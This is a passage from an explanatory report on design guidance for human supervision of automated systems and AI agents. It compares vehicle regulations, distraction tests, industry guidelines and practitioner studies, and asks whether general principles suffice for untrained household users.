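The requirements change when the car does more of the driving. Regulation No. 157 covers systems that let the driver stop watching the road in certain conditions. The car must check that the driver could still take over, and it counts the driver as available only if it has detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. After asking the driver to take over, it must normally allow at least ten seconds before it starts to stop. A newer regulation, No. 171, covers systems that do more of the driving under the driver's supervision, and includes checks on where the driver is looking.

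A designer can build a display from these rules and test whether it passes. But the track test examines the car and provides little information about its owner. A driver who touches the wheel every 14 seconds will never see the first warning, however little attention they are paying. Ford's BlueCruise had a similar problem with brief glances at the road.

In its voluntary 2013 guidelines on distracting screens, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, recommends that manufacturers test a task, such as entering an address, on 24 drivers from four age groups who haven't used the device before. For at least 21 of them, glances away from the road should average no more than two seconds and total no more than 12 seconds, and no more than 15% of the glances should last longer than two seconds. A task on which a quarter of all drivers would exceed these limits has about a 12% chance of passing. The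 guidelines predate today's driver assistance and cover screens more than automation, but they show that a regulator can set a numerical test of ordinary people's behaviour without prescribing what the screen looks like.

| Guidance | Varies with autonomy? | Varies with expertise? | Varies with domain? | Pattern, threshold or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's 18 guidelines | No, though products should do less when unsure | No | No | Patterns, added later; inspection by designers |
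| Google's guidebook | Yes, by risk and in phases | In places, as with percentages | Mostly through risk | Patterns |
| ISO 9241-810 | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement | None |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes, with the task's phase and risk | Yes, but with no method | Partly, as in how human-like to be | Inspection by designers |
| UN vehicle regulations | Yes | No | Road vehicles only | All three |
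| US distraction guidelines | No | No, but they test new users | Road vehicles only | Threshold and test |

Practical guidance on designing for untrained users is thin for general AI products but not for cars. Even for cars, nobody has set different display rules for novices and experts. Regulators chose limits that have to work for every driver.

Cars are easier to regulate in this way because they do one job, the danger develops over seconds, and a sensor can detect a hand on the wheel. An agent may book travel one day and dispute an electricity bill the next, and there is no sensor for whether a user has understood a cancellation policy. But some tasks are common enough to test separately. For purchases, companies could agree on a test in which testers show new users a payment page with the wrong date and count how many refuse it.

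### How designers use the guidelines

Few researchers have studied what designers do with this advice. In the most direct study, *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (2023), Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues interviewed 31 designers, product managers and others about Google's guidebook.

These practitioners used it to solve design problems, as its writers intended. They also used it to teach themselves and their colleagues about AI, to give designers and engineers a common vocabulary, and to develop their own companies' guidelines. The last use suggests that teams often need to adapt general advice before they can apply it to their own products.

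They most wanted help at an earlier stage, with deciding which problem to solve and whether AI was suitable for it. Most guidelines begin after that decision. A designer can follow all their advice on explanations and corrections while working on an agent that should never have been allowed to buy non-refundable flights. The space-robotics interviews pointed to a similar order of events.

Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 professionals from 14 organisations for *Solving Separation-of-Concerns Problems in Collaborative Design of Human-AI Systems through Leaky Abstractions* and found another obstacle. Designers of ordinary software can specify a screen and hand it to engineers, but the right screen for an AI system depends on what the model gets wrong, which the usual division of work hides from designers. Teams improvised documents and prototypes to share the details.

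Guidelines can't supply a product's error rate. A designer can follow Microsoft's instruction to make clear how well a product works only after someone has measured, for example, how often the Lisbon agent misreads a school calendar. Otherwise, the designer is likely to write "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the page, which is true of every AI product and doesn't help the parent decide what to check.

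Both studies came before the current agents went on sale. Yildirim and colleagues spoke to people who had chosen to use the guidebook, so their sample probably leaves out designers who had tried it and given up. Neither study measured whether the guidelines led to better products.

### Guidance for designers without human-factors training

Some guidance is advertised as being for non-specialists, which can be misleading here because the term refers to the designers who read it, and the people who use their systems may be highly trained.

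*Human Factors in highly automated systems* (2022), a white paper from CIEHF, the UK's professional body for ergonomics, is for people who influence decisions about technology but have little or no background in human factors. One of its nine principles is that automation nearly always changes people's work instead of removing it. Another is that managers should avoid unrealistic assumptions about how well someone can monitor a system when there is little to do for long periods. Taking the principle about monitoring seriously might have led a manager at Uber to question putting a single operator in each test car.

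The institute also asks decision-makers to state, for each task, which of four functions the automation can perform and when it may do so without human oversight. These are essentially Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's four stages, and they are a good way to specify the Lisbon agent. The principles help managers ask better questions, but designers will need more detailed guidance to answer them.

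*Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (SafeTeam Consortium, 2023), from an EU-funded aviation project, offers a procedure for researchers and practitioners with little or no human-factors experience. It aims for "80% of the results for 20% of the cost". The procedure has three phases, all built on hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a goal into smaller and smaller tasks.

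In the first phase, the team describes the existing system and the tasks people do in it. In the second, it decides which tasks the person and the machine should each perform and how they will work together. In the third, it looks for ways the proposed collaboration could go wrong. The result is a list of design considerations for the developers. An appendix explains how to conduct interviews.

The method would also work quite well for a household. A team studying how a family books holidays now might find that one parent looks up the school dates while the other checks the passports. The team would then avoid sending every approval prompt to a single phone. In the last phase, it might ask what happens if the agent finds a cheap fare while the parent who knows the dates is at work.

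But the consortium developed its method alongside two aviation projects, where the users are professionals. The method is meant mainly for improving existing systems and may need changes if used to design an entirely new one. The consortium adds that the method doesn't solve every problem of interface design and can't ensure safety by itself. It advises organisations with more expertise to use fuller methods.

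A small company building an AI travel agent for families may have designers who have never studied human factors and users who have never supervised a machine. The white paper and the SafeTeam method help with the designers' inexperience, but they don't cover which warnings a parent will understand.

### Are general principles enough?

There is a good case for keeping guidance general, because a precise rule for one product would be wrong for another, and products change faster than committees can revise their rules. If a regulator had responded to the first coding agents by requiring a person to approve every command, the rule would have mandated the weaker safeguard. In Anthropic's later experiment, an automatic checker caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Horvitz's more general advice from 1999, to weigh the value of asking a question against the disruption of interrupting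 the user, still applies to agents that didn't exist then.

Zhu and colleagues respond to the criticism that principles are too vague. They agree that principles aren't sufficient alone, but argue that designers can use them to inspect products and decide what to measure. For example, designers can apply "shared control" by checking whether users can inspect, interrupt, override or redirect the agent.

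That improves on the bare principle, but it only tests whether the controls exist. Dots would seem to do well on it, with an activity view, a pause control and approvals for purchases. So would the coding agent in Anthropic's experiment, whose testers could have refused every dangerous command but approved most of them. For untrained users, it is more important to measure how many mistakes they catch with the controls.

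General principles also give little help when they conflict. Making an agent's intentions visible means showing the parent more, which conflicts with limiting interruptions. For a €600 purchase, a designer has to decide which principle matters more, and either choice would follow the guidelines.

Rapid change is a weaker objection to tests than to rules about appearance. Regulators have repeatedly amended the vehicle regulations as cars have taken over more of the driving. A test of what people do can last even longer because it doesn't specify the display. If a company replaced its approval prompts with an automatic checker, it could run the same trial with the same wrong date and see whether fewer bad bookings got through. The test would need new errors from time to time, or companies would design for the old ones.

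When guidance is general, users have to do more of the work. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an approver is expected to judge each step as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the plan and everything that came before. They also find that AWS and Salesforce discuss the roles people can play in supervising agents but overlook how people behave after hours of supervising.

They recommend that developers build interfaces that help people stay aware of what an agent is doing, with deliberate pauses at important points. They also recommend that organisations deploying agents train their overseers, rotate them before they tire and keep them in practice. A family has no such organisation to support it, so a product used at home has to do both jobs.
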